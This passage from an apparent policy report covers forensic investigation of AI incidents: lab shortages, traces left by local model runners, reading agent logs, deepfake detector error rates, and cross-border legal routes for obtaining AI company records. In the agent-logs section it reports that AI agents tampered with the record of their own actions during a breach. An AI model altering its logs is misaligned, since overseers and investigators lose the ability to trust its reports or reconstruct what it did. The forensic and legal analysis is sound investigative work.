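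Accreditation suits techniques that change slowly, but AI software changes quickly. After one minor update, LM Studio, a program for running AI models on a home computer, began storing its model files in two separate places. A laboratory that had already validated its search procedure would have had to revise it.

### Shortages and queues

Most African police agencies cannot equip the laboratory described above. In INTERPOL's 2026 survey, 94% of agencies said they did not have enough digital forensic tools. A separate 78% figure for shortages combines budgets, vehicles, phone-tracking equipment and specialist staff, so it does not measure a lack of money alone. Only 17% of countries had cybercrime units of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. The previous year's survey (INTERPOL, 2025) found that 29% of countries had a digital evidence repository. Countries without one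 may be able to copy a drive correctly but have no proper place to keep the copy.

A unit of eight people could just about fill the laboratory's roles if it did nothing else. Jones and colleagues suggest that countries with fewer resources train each person in several roles or outsource some of the work. This is sensible, but an examiner who copies the disk, analyses it and reviews the result will probably miss her own mistakes.

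Ireland's larger team, the Garda National Cyber Crime Bureau, examines devices for all kinds of criminal investigations and had 81 staff in 2025, according to Gript (2026). In 2022 its waiting list was around three years, against a target of less than one, according to the Irish Examiner's *Garda cyber unit cases rise 22% but backlog persists*. Ireland's Policing Authority called the backlog a "critical weakness", according to Irish Legal News' *An Garda Síochána continuing to struggle with backlog of seized devices*.

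The bureau then made progress, closing 2,017 cases and opening 1,517 from 2022 to 2024, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 581* (2025). In 2025, up to mid-December, new cases again slightly outnumbered closed ones, by 607 to 569. An official assessment, PCSA's *Performance Assessment Report 2025* (2026), found "some positive progress" in the force's ability to deal with cybercrime.

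By these figures, the bureau closed about seven cases per staff member in 2025. At that rate, a unit of eight would close fewer than 60 cases a year. This is only a rough guide, because not everyone in the bureau examines devices and a case may involve one phone or thirty.

England and Wales have many more examiners but still have a long queue. In 2022 the police inspectorate found more than 25,000 devices waiting (HMICFRS, *how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*). In February 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee put the number at over 20,000. The lower figure may not be a real fall, because Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for Britain's police chiefs, said in evidence to the committee (*Forensic science*, 2025) that the number had stayed about the same since 2022. She added that forces start counting at different points, so one may count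 a phone when an officer seizes it and another only when it reaches the forensic unit weeks or months later.

Some computers in England and Wales wait more than 12 months for forensic examination, despite police spending an estimated £500 million to £550 million, by their own figures, on in-house physical and digital forensic work.

A national AI incident would probably skip the queue for forensic examination. Meir said that every force can respond to a priority case, and most governments would surely treat an attack on a hospital as one. Long queues do more damage to investigations of AI harms that look minor, such as a single cloned voice, but may turn out to be part of a pattern. Moving examiners to an AI case also delays other victims' cases. At the Irish bureau, the most common type of case involves child sexual exploitation material.

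### Finding an open-weight model on a seized computer

If the suspect used an open-weight model on his own laptop to write his script for the phone call, any record of it will be on that laptop.

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested what traces three popular programs for running AI models locally leave behind. He installed each one on clean Windows and Linux virtual machines, entered ten prompts, shut the machines down normally, and searched the disk images.

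| Program | What he recovered from the disk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and all the replies, with times, model and settings | Nothing from the scripted conversation |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed at its command line | The replies; its history file also omits prompts sent by other software |
| llama.cpp | Prompts typed as part of the command that started the program | Everything typed in an interactive session |

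The laptop's working memory may hold the only record of the prompts from the interactive llama.cpp sessions, so the officer could lose them permanently by switching the machine off.

Besides conversations, LM Studio keeps text extracted from documents that the user asked the model to read, sometimes after the user has deleted the originals. In a fraud case, this text might include the victim's invoices. LM Studio also keeps a separate record of requests from other software, which could expose a script that was generating phishing emails in bulk.

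The model file's header also gives the model's design, size and degree of compression, and the file's hash can show that it matches a particular published model. The file proves that the model was on the laptop, but not that the suspect used it or that it wrote a particular email. To show either, the examiner needs a saved conversation or other evidence of a link.

Murtuza worked under favourable conditions. He assumed that the suspect had not used full disk encryption or specialised software to destroy files. He tested only programs for text models, in their August 2025 versions, so the voice-cloning software in the invented case would need its own research. Jones and colleagues recommend experimenting with an unfamiliar app on a test device to learn what its traces mean, which a small laboratory can do if it can spare one person for a week.

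Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp over an easier-to-use program may indicate that a suspect is technically skilled and wary of investigators. Courts should be careful with that inference, because many programmers use llama.cpp for ordinary reasons.

This is one of the more hopeful areas for governments without a frontier developer. Checking a disk image for these folders takes almost no effort, and an American laboratory examining the same laptop would have no better access to the evidence.

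### Reading an agent's logs

A forensic laboratory often receives an AI agent's logs as a file copied by the company rather than by the examiner. The examiner can hash the file on arrival and later show that nobody has changed it since. To say anything about its earlier history, she needs to know who exported it, when, from which system, and whether the company calculated a hash at the time. She also needs to know which events the system was set up to record, or she might mistake a gap in the logs for a period when the agent did nothing.

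The agent may have tampered with the record of its actions, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. The best check is a second record that the agent could not access. If the agent's log shows a request for a file from a ministry's server, the server's log should show a matching request at the same time.

Matching the records requires reliable clocks. Jones and colleagues advise comparing the call times on a phone with the phone company's billing records, because the phone's clock may be wrong, and the same precaution makes sense for agents. The examiner should also ask for the full text the model received. Murtuza notes that LM Studio reformats a user's prompt before passing it to the model, so the saved conversation can differ from the model's input. The difference may be much larger with an agent, because the surrounding software adds standing instructions, search results and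 web page text.

### Reproducing what a model did

Under the principles in the Council of Europe manual, an independent person should be able to repeat the examiner's steps and get the same result. This works for a disk, but an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each word partly at random.

The examiner can deal with this by running the model many times and reporting how often the behaviour occurs. A few runs are rarely enough. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts on average, 100 runs have only a 63% chance of producing one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 runs. Even 100 runs without a dangerous answer do not rule out the behaviour, since they are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A defence expert who repeats the test should expect a similar rate rather than identical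 answers.

With an open-weight model, the seized drive contains the model and perhaps the settings the suspect used, so both sides can run it as often as they like. If they also have the original random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices), they may be able to reproduce the exact text on similar hardware.

If the model ran on a company's servers and the company has since withdrawn that version, the examiner has to rely on logs from the time of the incident. She should state clearly in her report that nobody has reproduced the behaviour.

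### Authenticating suspected synthetic media

The bank recorded the fraudulent call, and the laboratory has to determine whether the director's voice is synthetic. Detection software can give a score in seconds, but its accuracy depends heavily on the type of file.

Compression is a common problem, because messaging apps discard the fine detail that many detectors rely on. In *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019), the best detector classified 99% of uncompressed video images correctly but only 81% of heavily compressed ones. Accuracy can also depend on whose face is shown. Trinh and Liu (2021) tested three detectors in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* and found error rates that differed by up to 10.7% between groups sorted by race and gender. A widely used set of training videos overwhelmingly showed white people.

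For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues collected images, audio and video that had circulated online, in 52 languages. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but did not match human forensic analysts. The new files differed from the old ones in many ways, so the drop doesn't show how much language contributed.

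The generators and detectors have changed since these tests. A laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka therefore needs to test its own detector on recordings in local languages, sent through the apps that people there use. A few hundred recordings known to be genuine would be enough to reveal a serious false alarm problem.

Even a fairly good detector can mislead a court when most of the files it checks are genuine. Suppose police run 1,000 files through a detector and 5% of them are synthetic. The detector catches 90% of synthetic files (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of genuine ones (its specificity).

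| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 140 files, but only 45 of them are synthetic. A flagged file is therefore about 32% likely to be synthetic, so an expert who told the court that the detector is "90% accurate" would seriously mislead it.

A file flagged by the same detector is more likely to be synthetic if there was already good reason to suspect it. The detector flags 90% of synthetic files and 10% of genuine ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a file is synthetic by nine. In the batch of 1,000 files, a flag raises those odds from 1:19 to 9:19. If the director can prove he was on a plane during the call, the odds may be 1:1 before anyone runs the detector, and a flag then raises the probability to 90%. The flag is useful support for the other evidence, but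 would be a weak basis for a conviction on its own.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Both detectors would then flag about 50 files, of which around 40 would be synthetic. But detectors with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement may be much smaller.

The laboratory will also face suspects who claim that genuine recordings are fake. If a recording was as likely to be synthetic as genuine before testing, it still has a 10% chance of being synthetic after passing the detector.

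The best evidence about a recording is often found outside it. Examiners can look for the original file on the device that made it, check phone company records for the call, and ask where the supposed speaker was at the time. In the invented case, a voice-cloning program on the suspect's laptop, together with samples of the director's speech and a saved copy of the fake, would be far more persuasive than any detector's score. Examiners can find such evidence with ordinary forensic skills.

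### Can AI make up for the shortage of examiners?

AI tools can already transcribe and translate recordings, sort images, summarise messages, and pick out unusual steps in an agent's log of thousands of actions. They can also help an analyst write a small program to read the files of an unfamiliar app. These uses are fairly safe when the tool points to something on the disk, because a person can check the original.

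The tool's omissions are harder to check. If it searches a laptop for signs of fraud, it may skip a message that would clear the suspect without anyone noticing. At the House of Lords committee's hearing, Lord Burnett of Maldon asked whether British police also search for material that helps the defence. Meir said that they do and that all the material remains available. A laboratory can measure the risk by planting known items in a test image, including some that favour the defence, and counting how many the tool finds.

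Confidentiality limits which tools a laboratory can use. Murtuza argues that police cannot be allowed to upload case data to outside companies. The problem is worse in an AI incident, where the company that sells the best tool may be the one under investigation. A laboratory can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, but that requires suitable hardware and someone to maintain it.

Automation has so far shown little sign of shortening backlogs. About a third of forces in England and Wales use it to review material, yet the national backlog has hardly changed since 2022. Meir considers the steady backlog a partial success because the amount of data has grown. She may be right, but a national total can't show whether the forces that use automation have done better than those that don't.

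New tools can add work. According to the University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*, a study of 35 police forces found that a widely used scoring system for ranking cases had given examiners and officers extra tasks that affected the speed of their work. The system was not an AI tool, but an AI tool could easily have the same effect in a laboratory.

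The countries with the fewest examiners are also poorly placed to adopt AI. In INTERPOL's survey, 92% of African agencies named a lack of technical expertise as the main barrier. Someone has to choose the tool, test it on local material and notice when an update changes its results. That work will often fall to one of the few examiners whose time the tool was supposed to save. The examiner will also still have to testify, because a judge can't cross-examine software.

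Laboratories can reduce some of their workload without technology. Meir told the committee that officers tend to seize every device at a scene and ask for all of them to be examined at once. A laboratory can ask officers to state first what they are looking for, on which device and why.

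## Obtaining evidence held by companies abroad

Suppose the laptop in the voice-cloning case holds no AI model, but its browser history shows that the suspect used an American company's chatbot to write his script for the call. His prompts are then on a server that the local police cannot search. Their formal option is to ask the United States for mutual legal assistance (MLA). Several faster routes exist, but most cover only data about a user's account, and some of the most important records in an AI incident are not linked to any user.

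### From the police to an American company and back

The steps below follow the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), its Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) and the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014). The committee represents the countries that have joined the Budapest Convention.

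1. **Police and prosecutor.** The police tell the prosecutor which account they are interested in and for which dates. The prosecutor drafts a request that sets out the facts, quotes the law that the suspect may have broken, and explains how the evidence bears on the offence. If the suspect must not find out, the request has to ask for confidentiality.
2. **Central authority at home.** This office, often in the justice ministry, checks the request, arranges any translation and sends it. The United States cannot carry out a treaty request that comes from anyone else. A country without a treaty can email a letter of request, which the United States may grant in the expectation of similar help in return.
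3. **Office of International Affairs (OIA).** This part of the US Justice Department checks that the request complies with any treaty, gives enough information to locate the evidence, raises no ground for refusal, and meets the American legal test for that kind of evidence. If something is missing, OIA sends questions back and the request waits.
4. **Federal judge.** A lawyer from OIA or from a local federal prosecutor's office applies for a court order. For a search warrant, an FBI agent swears to the facts.
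5. **Company.** The company receives an American order, much as it would in a domestic case, and hands over the records.
6. **FBI reviewers.** Contractors remove anything that the warrant does not cover. This can take a long time if there is a lot of material or it is in a foreign language.
7. **Return.** OIA sends the evidence to the central authority, which passes it to the prosecutor.

The legal test depends on what the prosecutor wants:

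| Evidence | What the American court issues | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Content of communications | Search warrant | Probable cause, and the conduct is a crime in both countries |
| Subscriber and traffic data | Court order | Specific facts showing that the data are relevant and material |
| Business records | Subpoena | Relevance |
| Compulsory interview | Subpoena | Relevance |
| Records or interviews that someone volunteers | Nothing; OIA simply asks | Relevance |

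To show probable cause, the prosecutor needs trustworthy information that a crime took place and that evidence of it is probably in the account. The U.S. Department of Justice asks foreign authorities to summarise their evidence instead of reciting their conclusions (*A Brief Explanation of Probable Cause for Foreign Authorities*, 2022). The suspect's browser history would help a lot because it ties a particular account to the morning of the call. A detective's hunch that AI must have written a phishing email would not show probable cause, because it doesn't identify an account.

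A developer's records of its own models and tests look more like business records than a user's communications. If American courts treat them as business records, a foreign prosecutor would need to show only that they are relevant, which is a lower standard than the one for a suspect's chats. The Justice Department's examples do not mention AI, so this is an inference. The prosecutor would still need a suspected offence, and many AI incidents do not involve one.

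### Why states refuse

Under the Budapest Convention, a state may refuse a request for evidence that concerns a political offence or that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The Cybercrime Convention Committee found that some states also refuse requests that concern minor cases or would take too much work, without publishing their thresholds. Such refusals could hinder investigations of AI harms that look trivial individually. The United States may also refuse requests concerning speech that its constitution protects.

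Many requests fail simply because they ask for too much data, leave out a required fact or are poorly translated. Armenia and Belgium described a vicious circle in which the other state wanted the very evidence they lacked before it would help. The victim of an AI agent's intrusion could easily end up in this position.

Dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries, can be hard to meet for new AI offences. Both countries' laws must punish the underlying conduct, though they can name the offence differently. If American law has no equivalent of the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering, an Australian request for a search warrant based on that offence could fail. The Justice Department lists dual criminality as a requirement only for searches and for the content of communications, so a subpoena for business records might still be possible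 unless the treaty adds the same condition.

### How long a request takes

In the committee's 2014 assessment, ten countries, including Australia, Belgium and Norway, complained of delays of 6 to 24 months. Investigators often gave up. Police forces shared data informally 10 to 50 times as often as they used mutual legal assistance (MLA), even though courts in many countries could not accept data shared this way as evidence.

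American delays had several causes. In 2013 OIA had about 4,500 foreign requests pending, and its lawyers carried an average of 264 cases each. The lawyers generally put American cases first. Latvia's prosecutor general called a press conference that year to complain about the lack of replies.

The United States then created specialist teams, and the FBI's average time fell from 12–18 months to about four months for December 2016 to May 2020. But that average covers only the FBI's part of the work, and it measures single items, such as one account or one interview, rather than complete requests. Meanwhile, new cases at OIA rose by nearly 70% between the 2014 and 2020 fiscal years. The federal prosecutors for Northern California, where many of the companies are, had two people working full time on foreign requests. Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit*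 (May 2024) reported that OIA's long-standing difficulties appeared to have got worse.

The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), from the EU's police and judicial cooperation agencies, Europol and Eurojust, includes a more recent survey about practice in 2024. Of the judicial officials who responded from EU countries, 73% named the length of the procedure as a main problem when seeking evidence from outside the EU, as did 67% of officials from non-EU countries.

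In the same survey, 41% of officials in the EU said that they had at least once found the data already gone when they sent their request. Excluding the 43% who had made no such requests that year, the share was about 72%. The corresponding share outside the EU was about 57%, based on only around 15 people. These figures count officials who met the problem at least once, so the share of requests that fail this way could be much lower.

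### How a log expires before the request arrives

In a hypothetical case, a criminal directs a company's AI agent to break into a hospital's billing system on 2 March 2026. The company deletes its logs after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default for business customers in 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Logs if nobody asks for preservation | Logs if police ask on 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The hospital notices the intrusion | Stored | Stored |
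| 19 March | Police trace it to the company's service | Stored | Stored |
| 20 March | Police can ask for preservation | Stored | The company sets a copy aside |
| 1 April | The 30 days end | Deleted | Copy remains |
| 30 April | The central authority sends the MLA request | None | Copy remains |
| 18 June | The first 90 days of preservation end | None | Police have renewed, so the copy remains |
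| 7 September | An American judge signs the warrant | None | The company hands over the copy |
| 30 October | The reply arrives | No evidence | Complete logs |

This example assumes that everyone acts quickly. The hospital notices the incident within ten days, and the reply takes six months, the fast end of the range that countries reported in 2014. Even so, without a preservation request, the logs are gone four weeks before the MLA request leaves the country.

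A preservation request asks a company to keep specified data while the authorities prepare the legal order to disclose it. The company doesn't hand anything over yet, so the request needs much less justification. American law provides for 90 days, renewable once for another 90. In the example, the renewed period would end on 16 September, nine days after the warrant. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to preserve data for at least 60 days at another party's request and, once the MLA request arrives, to keep the data until they have decided on that request, but a prosecutor should still keep track of the renewal date.

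Preserving data can also help meet the legal test. The Justice Department warns that a judge may refuse a warrant if the information is old, and gives the example of year-old emails that the provider has probably stopped storing. If a company keeps logs for only 30 days, a judge would have the same reason to doubt that they still exist after about a month. A prosecutor can remove that doubt by showing that the company has preserved a copy.

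However, a preservation request saves only the records that exist on the day it arrives, so it cannot help if the developer stored nothing under its agreement with the customer. By the time Australia learned of the Medicare breach, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. OpenAI still had records in that case because it was running the agent itself, and companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep records of their internal runs.

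### The faster routes and who may use them

| Route | Who may use it | What it can reach | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Anyone may ask; Budapest Convention parties owe one another help | Stored data, which the company keeps but does not disclose | Convention had 82 parties on 2 June |
| 24/7 contact points | Parties to the Convention | Urgent advice, preservation, help with requests | Working, but unevenly |
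| Voluntary disclosure | Police forces that the company accepts | Usually subscriber and traffic data | Depends on each company |
| Emergency disclosure | The same, usually when there is a threat to life | Sometimes content too | Depends on each company |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Governments that have one with the United States | Content and other data, for serious crimes | British agreement in force since 2022, Australian since 2024 |
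| EU e-evidence rules | EU members except Denmark | Subscriber, traffic and content data | Applied since 18 August |
| Second Additional Protocol | States that have ratified it | Subscriber data directly from companies; quicker help between governments | Four parties on 2 June; needs five |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | States that have ratified it | Electronic evidence of serious crimes | Three ratifications by April; needs 40 |

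Every party to the Budapest Convention must have a contact point that is available at all hours. In some countries it sits in a prosecutor's office and can carry out requests itself, while in others it only forwards them. The Cybercrime Convention Committee judged the contact points' role in mutual legal assistance too limited. In its 2026 report, INTERPOL counted 13 African parties to the Convention and found that they used these contact points inconsistently. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Seychelles among the countries invited to join. A country outside the Convention can still write to an American company and ask it to preserve data.

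**Voluntary and emergency disclosure.** American law lets companies give foreign police subscriber and traffic data without a court order, and content in an emergency. Not every country lets its own police request this data. Europol and Eurojust found that the law expressly allows such requests in 14 of the 27 EU members and in 10 of 13 other countries. Most of these countries also accept the data as evidence in court. The main difficulty for officials outside the EU was working out how and where to send a request, which 62% had trouble with.

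**CLOUD Act agreements.** The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets the US government make agreements under which a partner country's investigators can send orders directly to American companies, bypassing the MLA channel. Australia has such an agreement, but it would probably have been little use after the Medicare breach. The Act forbids partners to target a "United States person", which includes companies incorporated in the United States. Australia could use the agreement to obtain an Australian fraudster's chats, but probably not OpenAI's records of its own actions.

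Under the EU's e-evidence rules, a prosecutor in one member state can now order a provider in another to produce or preserve data. The provider has 10 days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, according to DCU Business School's *The e-Evidence Package*. Companies that serve the EU from elsewhere must appoint a representative there to receive these orders. ComplexDiscovery reports that in March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not shown they had fully written the accompanying directive into national law.

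It is also unclear whether the rules cover chatbots. The rules apply to services that let users communicate with one another, and to services for which storing users' data is a defining component. A chatbot that saves its users' conversations might fall into the second group, but its developer could argue that storage is incidental.

States outside the system may even lose some of the evidence that companies now disclose voluntarily. A Danish officer told Europol that companies might give voluntary requests a lower priority once they have to answer mandatory ones, and some companies said they might stop voluntary disclosure. These comments were about European police, but a company that stops voluntary disclosure in Europe may also stop it elsewhere.

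The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators ask companies in other member countries directly for subscriber data, and get faster help from other governments with traffic data and in emergencies, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*. Eurojust's president expected it to take effect in August 2026. However, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it by 2 June, and it takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not have started before 1 October. The United States would also have to ratify the Protocol before investigators could use it to obtain evidence in California, and in June the country had only signed.

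The UN Convention against Cybercrime is open to every state, which makes it attractive to countries outside the Budapest Convention, and it sets up its own 24/7 network. It will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). Viet Nam was only the third country to ratify (Viet Nam News, *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony in October 2025. Without American participation, the treaty could help a state get evidence from its neighbours but not from most frontier developers.

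A small state outside the EU with no CLOUD Act agreement can therefore only ask for data to be preserved, rely on what companies volunteer, and request evidence through ordinary mutual legal assistance.

### Which countries get data

Large platforms publish how many government requests they receive and how often they hand over data. Europol and Eurojust combined the 2024 figures of eight companies: Airbnb, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo. EU authorities made 303,289 requests, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018, and the share that succeeded rose from 58% to 76%.

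| Country | Requests in 2024 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,587 | 89% |
| Lithuania | 1,379 | 88% |
| Croatia | 631 | 84% |
| Germany | 140,179 | 79% |
| Ireland | 2,391 | 72% |
| France | 35,171 | 65% |
| Portugal | 4,012 | 59% |
| Italy | 7,499 | 57% |
| Slovakia | 26 | 42% |

Small countries do not seem to be at a disadvantage within the EU. Lithuania and Croatia had higher success rates than Germany, and much higher rates than France or Italy. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of request each country makes. France sent 19,186 emergency requests, more than half its total, while Germany sent 4,595. Success rates can also change sharply when a country makes few requests. Cyprus's rate rose from 0% in 2023, when it made fewer than 30 requests, to 92% in 2024.

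Whether a request succeeds depends at least as much on the company as on the country. Google provided data for 83% of requests, Meta for 74%, Yahoo for 41% and Reddit for 10%. The Google and Meta figures include partial disclosures, because both companies count any request for which they hand over at least some data.

Most of the companies' reasons for refusing requests are avoidable. Investigators write to the wrong legal entity, cite no valid law, ask for a "full dump" of an account, or identify a user by something that several people share. A small unit could avoid most of these mistakes with a good template and one officer who knows each company's rules. However, the evidence that such a specialist raises success rates is weak. EU countries with a single contact point for these requests had a success rate of 77%, compared with 73% for the others.

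We can infer little from these figures about countries outside Europe, and INTERPOL's surveys of African police do not fill the gap. In 2025, INTERPOL reported that 89% of the African countries it surveyed said their cooperation with private companies needed "significant" or "some" improvement. Its 2026 report says that 44% now report "significant or some improvement", down from 89%. The later report appears to have confused needing improvement with having improved. If both surveys asked about the need for improvement, cooperation has got much better, but if the second asked about progress, the two percentages cannot be compared. More usefully, the 2026 report says that African police lack clear, lawful channels for requesting data from Meta, TikTok and other platforms.

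### Records that have no user

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish counts of government requests for user data. These counts follow the format used by older platforms, so they show how often police ask about accounts but would not show how a company responds when a foreign government asks about the AI model itself. The combined European figures include no company whose main product is a chatbot. Google and Meta both build large AI models, but their totals do not separate chatbot records from other records.

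Police have only recently begun to see AI companies as a source of evidence. In Europol's survey about 2024, 8% of EU officers put AI platforms among the five kinds of online service most relevant to their investigations, up from none the year before, while 65% put social media in their top five.

The faster routes were built for ordinary criminal cases, in which a suspect has an account and the company stores his data. COBALT's *The new EU e-Evidence Regulation* describes electronic evidence as subscriber data, IP addresses, identifiers, emails and messages. Someone investigating an AI incident may want quite different things:

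| Record | Fastest legal route | Likely American test under MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder's name and connection times | Voluntary disclosure or an EU order | Specific facts |
| User's prompts and the replies | CLOUD Act agreement or an EU order | Probable cause |
| Safety filter's warning about a user | Unclear, since the company wrote it about an account | Probably stricter if it quotes the user |
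| Model version and change log | None, unless the company volunteers it | Probably relevance |
| Log of an internal test | None, unless the company volunteers it | Probably relevance |
| Engineer's explanation | Voluntary interview | Relevance |

Mutual legal assistance (MLA) and preservation under the Budapest Convention apply to any data stored on a computer, so they could cover a model's change log or a test record. The newer, faster tools mostly don't cover such records, so a foreign prosecutor must use MLA, the slowest procedure, to get the records that would best explain why an agent misbehaved. A safety investigator cannot use MLA at all unless a crime is suspected.

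Describing the evidence is also harder. Companies expect an email address, phone number or account name, and Europol and Eurojust advise investigators not to ask for data that the company doesn't have. An outsider may not know which records a developer keeps of its internal tests, or what it calls them. The best identifiers are probably in the victim's own records. Investigators could request every log of an agent that contacted a certain server address between 4 and 5 am on a certain day, along with its model version and settings at the time.

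Developers can volunteer records of their internal tests more freely than customers' chats. American law generally stops a company from giving the content of users' communications to a foreign government, except in an emergency or under a CLOUD Act agreement. It does not similarly bar a company from sharing its own record of an internal test in which no customer took part. OpenAI could therefore probably have given Australia the "supporting evidence" it offered without waiting for a court. A company may have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or its defence in a lawsuit, but users' privacy is seldom one of them.

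### Human rights objections and safeguards

Many people have good reason to worry about faster access to user data. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, politics and legal troubles, sometimes in more detail than they would put in an email. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is slow partly because officials in two countries and a judge review each request. When police write directly to a company, its staff have to decide whether a foreign order is lawful, and they may know little about that country's courts.

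The danger is greatest when the government requesting the data is abusive. The UN Convention allows cooperation on any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some states punish criticism of the government that severely. Critics also object that it leaves much of the protection of rights to national law. Its defenders point out that a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. This safeguard depends on the state being willing to refuse, so it doesn't protect dissidents whose data are in a country that treats its own dissidents the same way.

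Other instruments have stronger safeguards. Under the CLOUD Act, the US government must first certify that a partner's laws protect privacy and civil liberties. Each order must concern a serious crime, name a specific account, person or other identifier, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The Second Protocol has detailed data protection rules and lets a state require notice of orders that foreign investigators send to its companies. But a country with weak courts may never meet these conditions. Its fraud victims would then have to rely on MLA, even when their case has nothing to do with politics.

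The EU's Court of Justice set further limits in three 2024 judgments, which Europol and Eurojust summarise. Police don't need a judge's approval to identify who was using an IP address, if that is all they learn. They need prior approval from a court or an independent body for traffic and location data that reveal a person's private life, and may seek such data only for serious offences. They also need prior approval to search a seized phone, except in urgent cases, and must tell the owner once doing so would no longer harm the investigation. A chatbot's logs can reveal at least as much about a person as a phone's location history, so it would be odd to protect them less.

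A criminal could also abuse direct requests by posing as a police officer with an emergency to obtain a victim's address. Companies told Europol that verifying who is asking is one of their main problems, and Europol now gives them a list of genuine police email domains. A police force that still uses ordinary webmail, or that isn't on any list, will find it harder to get a quick answer, even if its request is genuine.

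Officials in the survey repeatedly complained that companies keep data too briefly or not at all. But if developers stored every conversation for years, hackers and abusive governments could take far more data, nearly all of it from people not suspected of anything. Targeted preservation is a better compromise because the company keeps only one account's data for a specific case. It works only if the police ask before the data is deleted, which makes early notice from developers more valuable.

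Most of these objections are weak when applied to requests for model versions, change logs and records of internal tests, which usually contain little personal data. A new agreement could let foreign investigators get these records quickly without making it easier to read users' chats. Developers would probably object that the records reveal trade secrets, or weaknesses that attackers could use. A court could limit who may read the records, or let investigators inspect them at the company's offices without taking copies.

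## Attributing an incident to a system, a person or a state

A company's logs can show which account told an AI agent to break into a hospital, but not whether the account's owner was at the keyboard or whether anyone was paying him. Governments use "attribution" for all of this, though it covers four questions, and different people tend to hold the evidence for each.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Who usually holds it |
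|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Synthetic audio or video; prompts; a rate of activity that no person could keep up | The victim, for fake media; the developer or the attacker, for intrusions |
| Which model? | Account records, saved conversations, model files | The developer, a hosting company or the attacker |
| Who directed it? | Subscriber and payment data, connection addresses, seized devices, witnesses | The developer, cloud and phone companies, banks, police |
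| Which organisation or state is responsible? | Servers and code shared with earlier operations, intercepted messages, records of who paid whom | Security companies and intelligence agencies |

An investigator who correctly identifies the AI system used in an incident can still be badly wrong about the person or state responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would have led police to the company the key was stolen from.

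### How much proof each accusation needs

No treaty sets a standard of proof for a government that publicly blames somebody for a cyberattack. UN member states agreed in 2015 that accusations against states should be substantiated, but that norm is voluntary and does not define what counts as substantiation. Intelligence agencies and security companies usually give their attributions a confidence level, such as "moderate" or "high".

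Sanctions need more evidence, because the people sanctioned can sue. British ministers must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a person was involved, and EU courts expect a solid factual basis. For a conviction, prosecutors in common-law countries must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and other legal systems set a similarly high standard.

| Question | Public statement | Sanctions | Conviction |
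|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | A stated level of confidence | Seldom matters | Matters if the offence mentions AI, or if AI explains how the defendant could have done it |
| Which model? | The same, though a mistake would harm an innocent developer | Seldom matters | Matters mainly in a case against the developer |
| Who directed it? | An alias or a group's name may be enough | Reasonable grounds or a solid factual basis for each name | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, normally including intent |
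| Which organisation or state? | No binding standard | The same test as for a person | Usually unnecessary, since criminal courts try individuals and companies |

A government that wants to hold another state legally responsible also has to connect the hackers to that state. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, private hackers' conduct counts as a state's own if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Merely tolerating a gang does not meet that test, though it may breach the state's other obligations.

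### How Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Albania did it

In February 2016 thieves used the SWIFT connection of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. SWIFT is the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The bank hired two American security firms, World Informatix and FireEye. In May the British company BAE Systems, working separately, showed that the thieves' software shared unusual code with malware from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government had blamed on North Korea.

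No one charged a named hacker until September 2018, 31 months after the theft, when the United States charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. By then the FBI had used about 100 search warrants to get into roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts.

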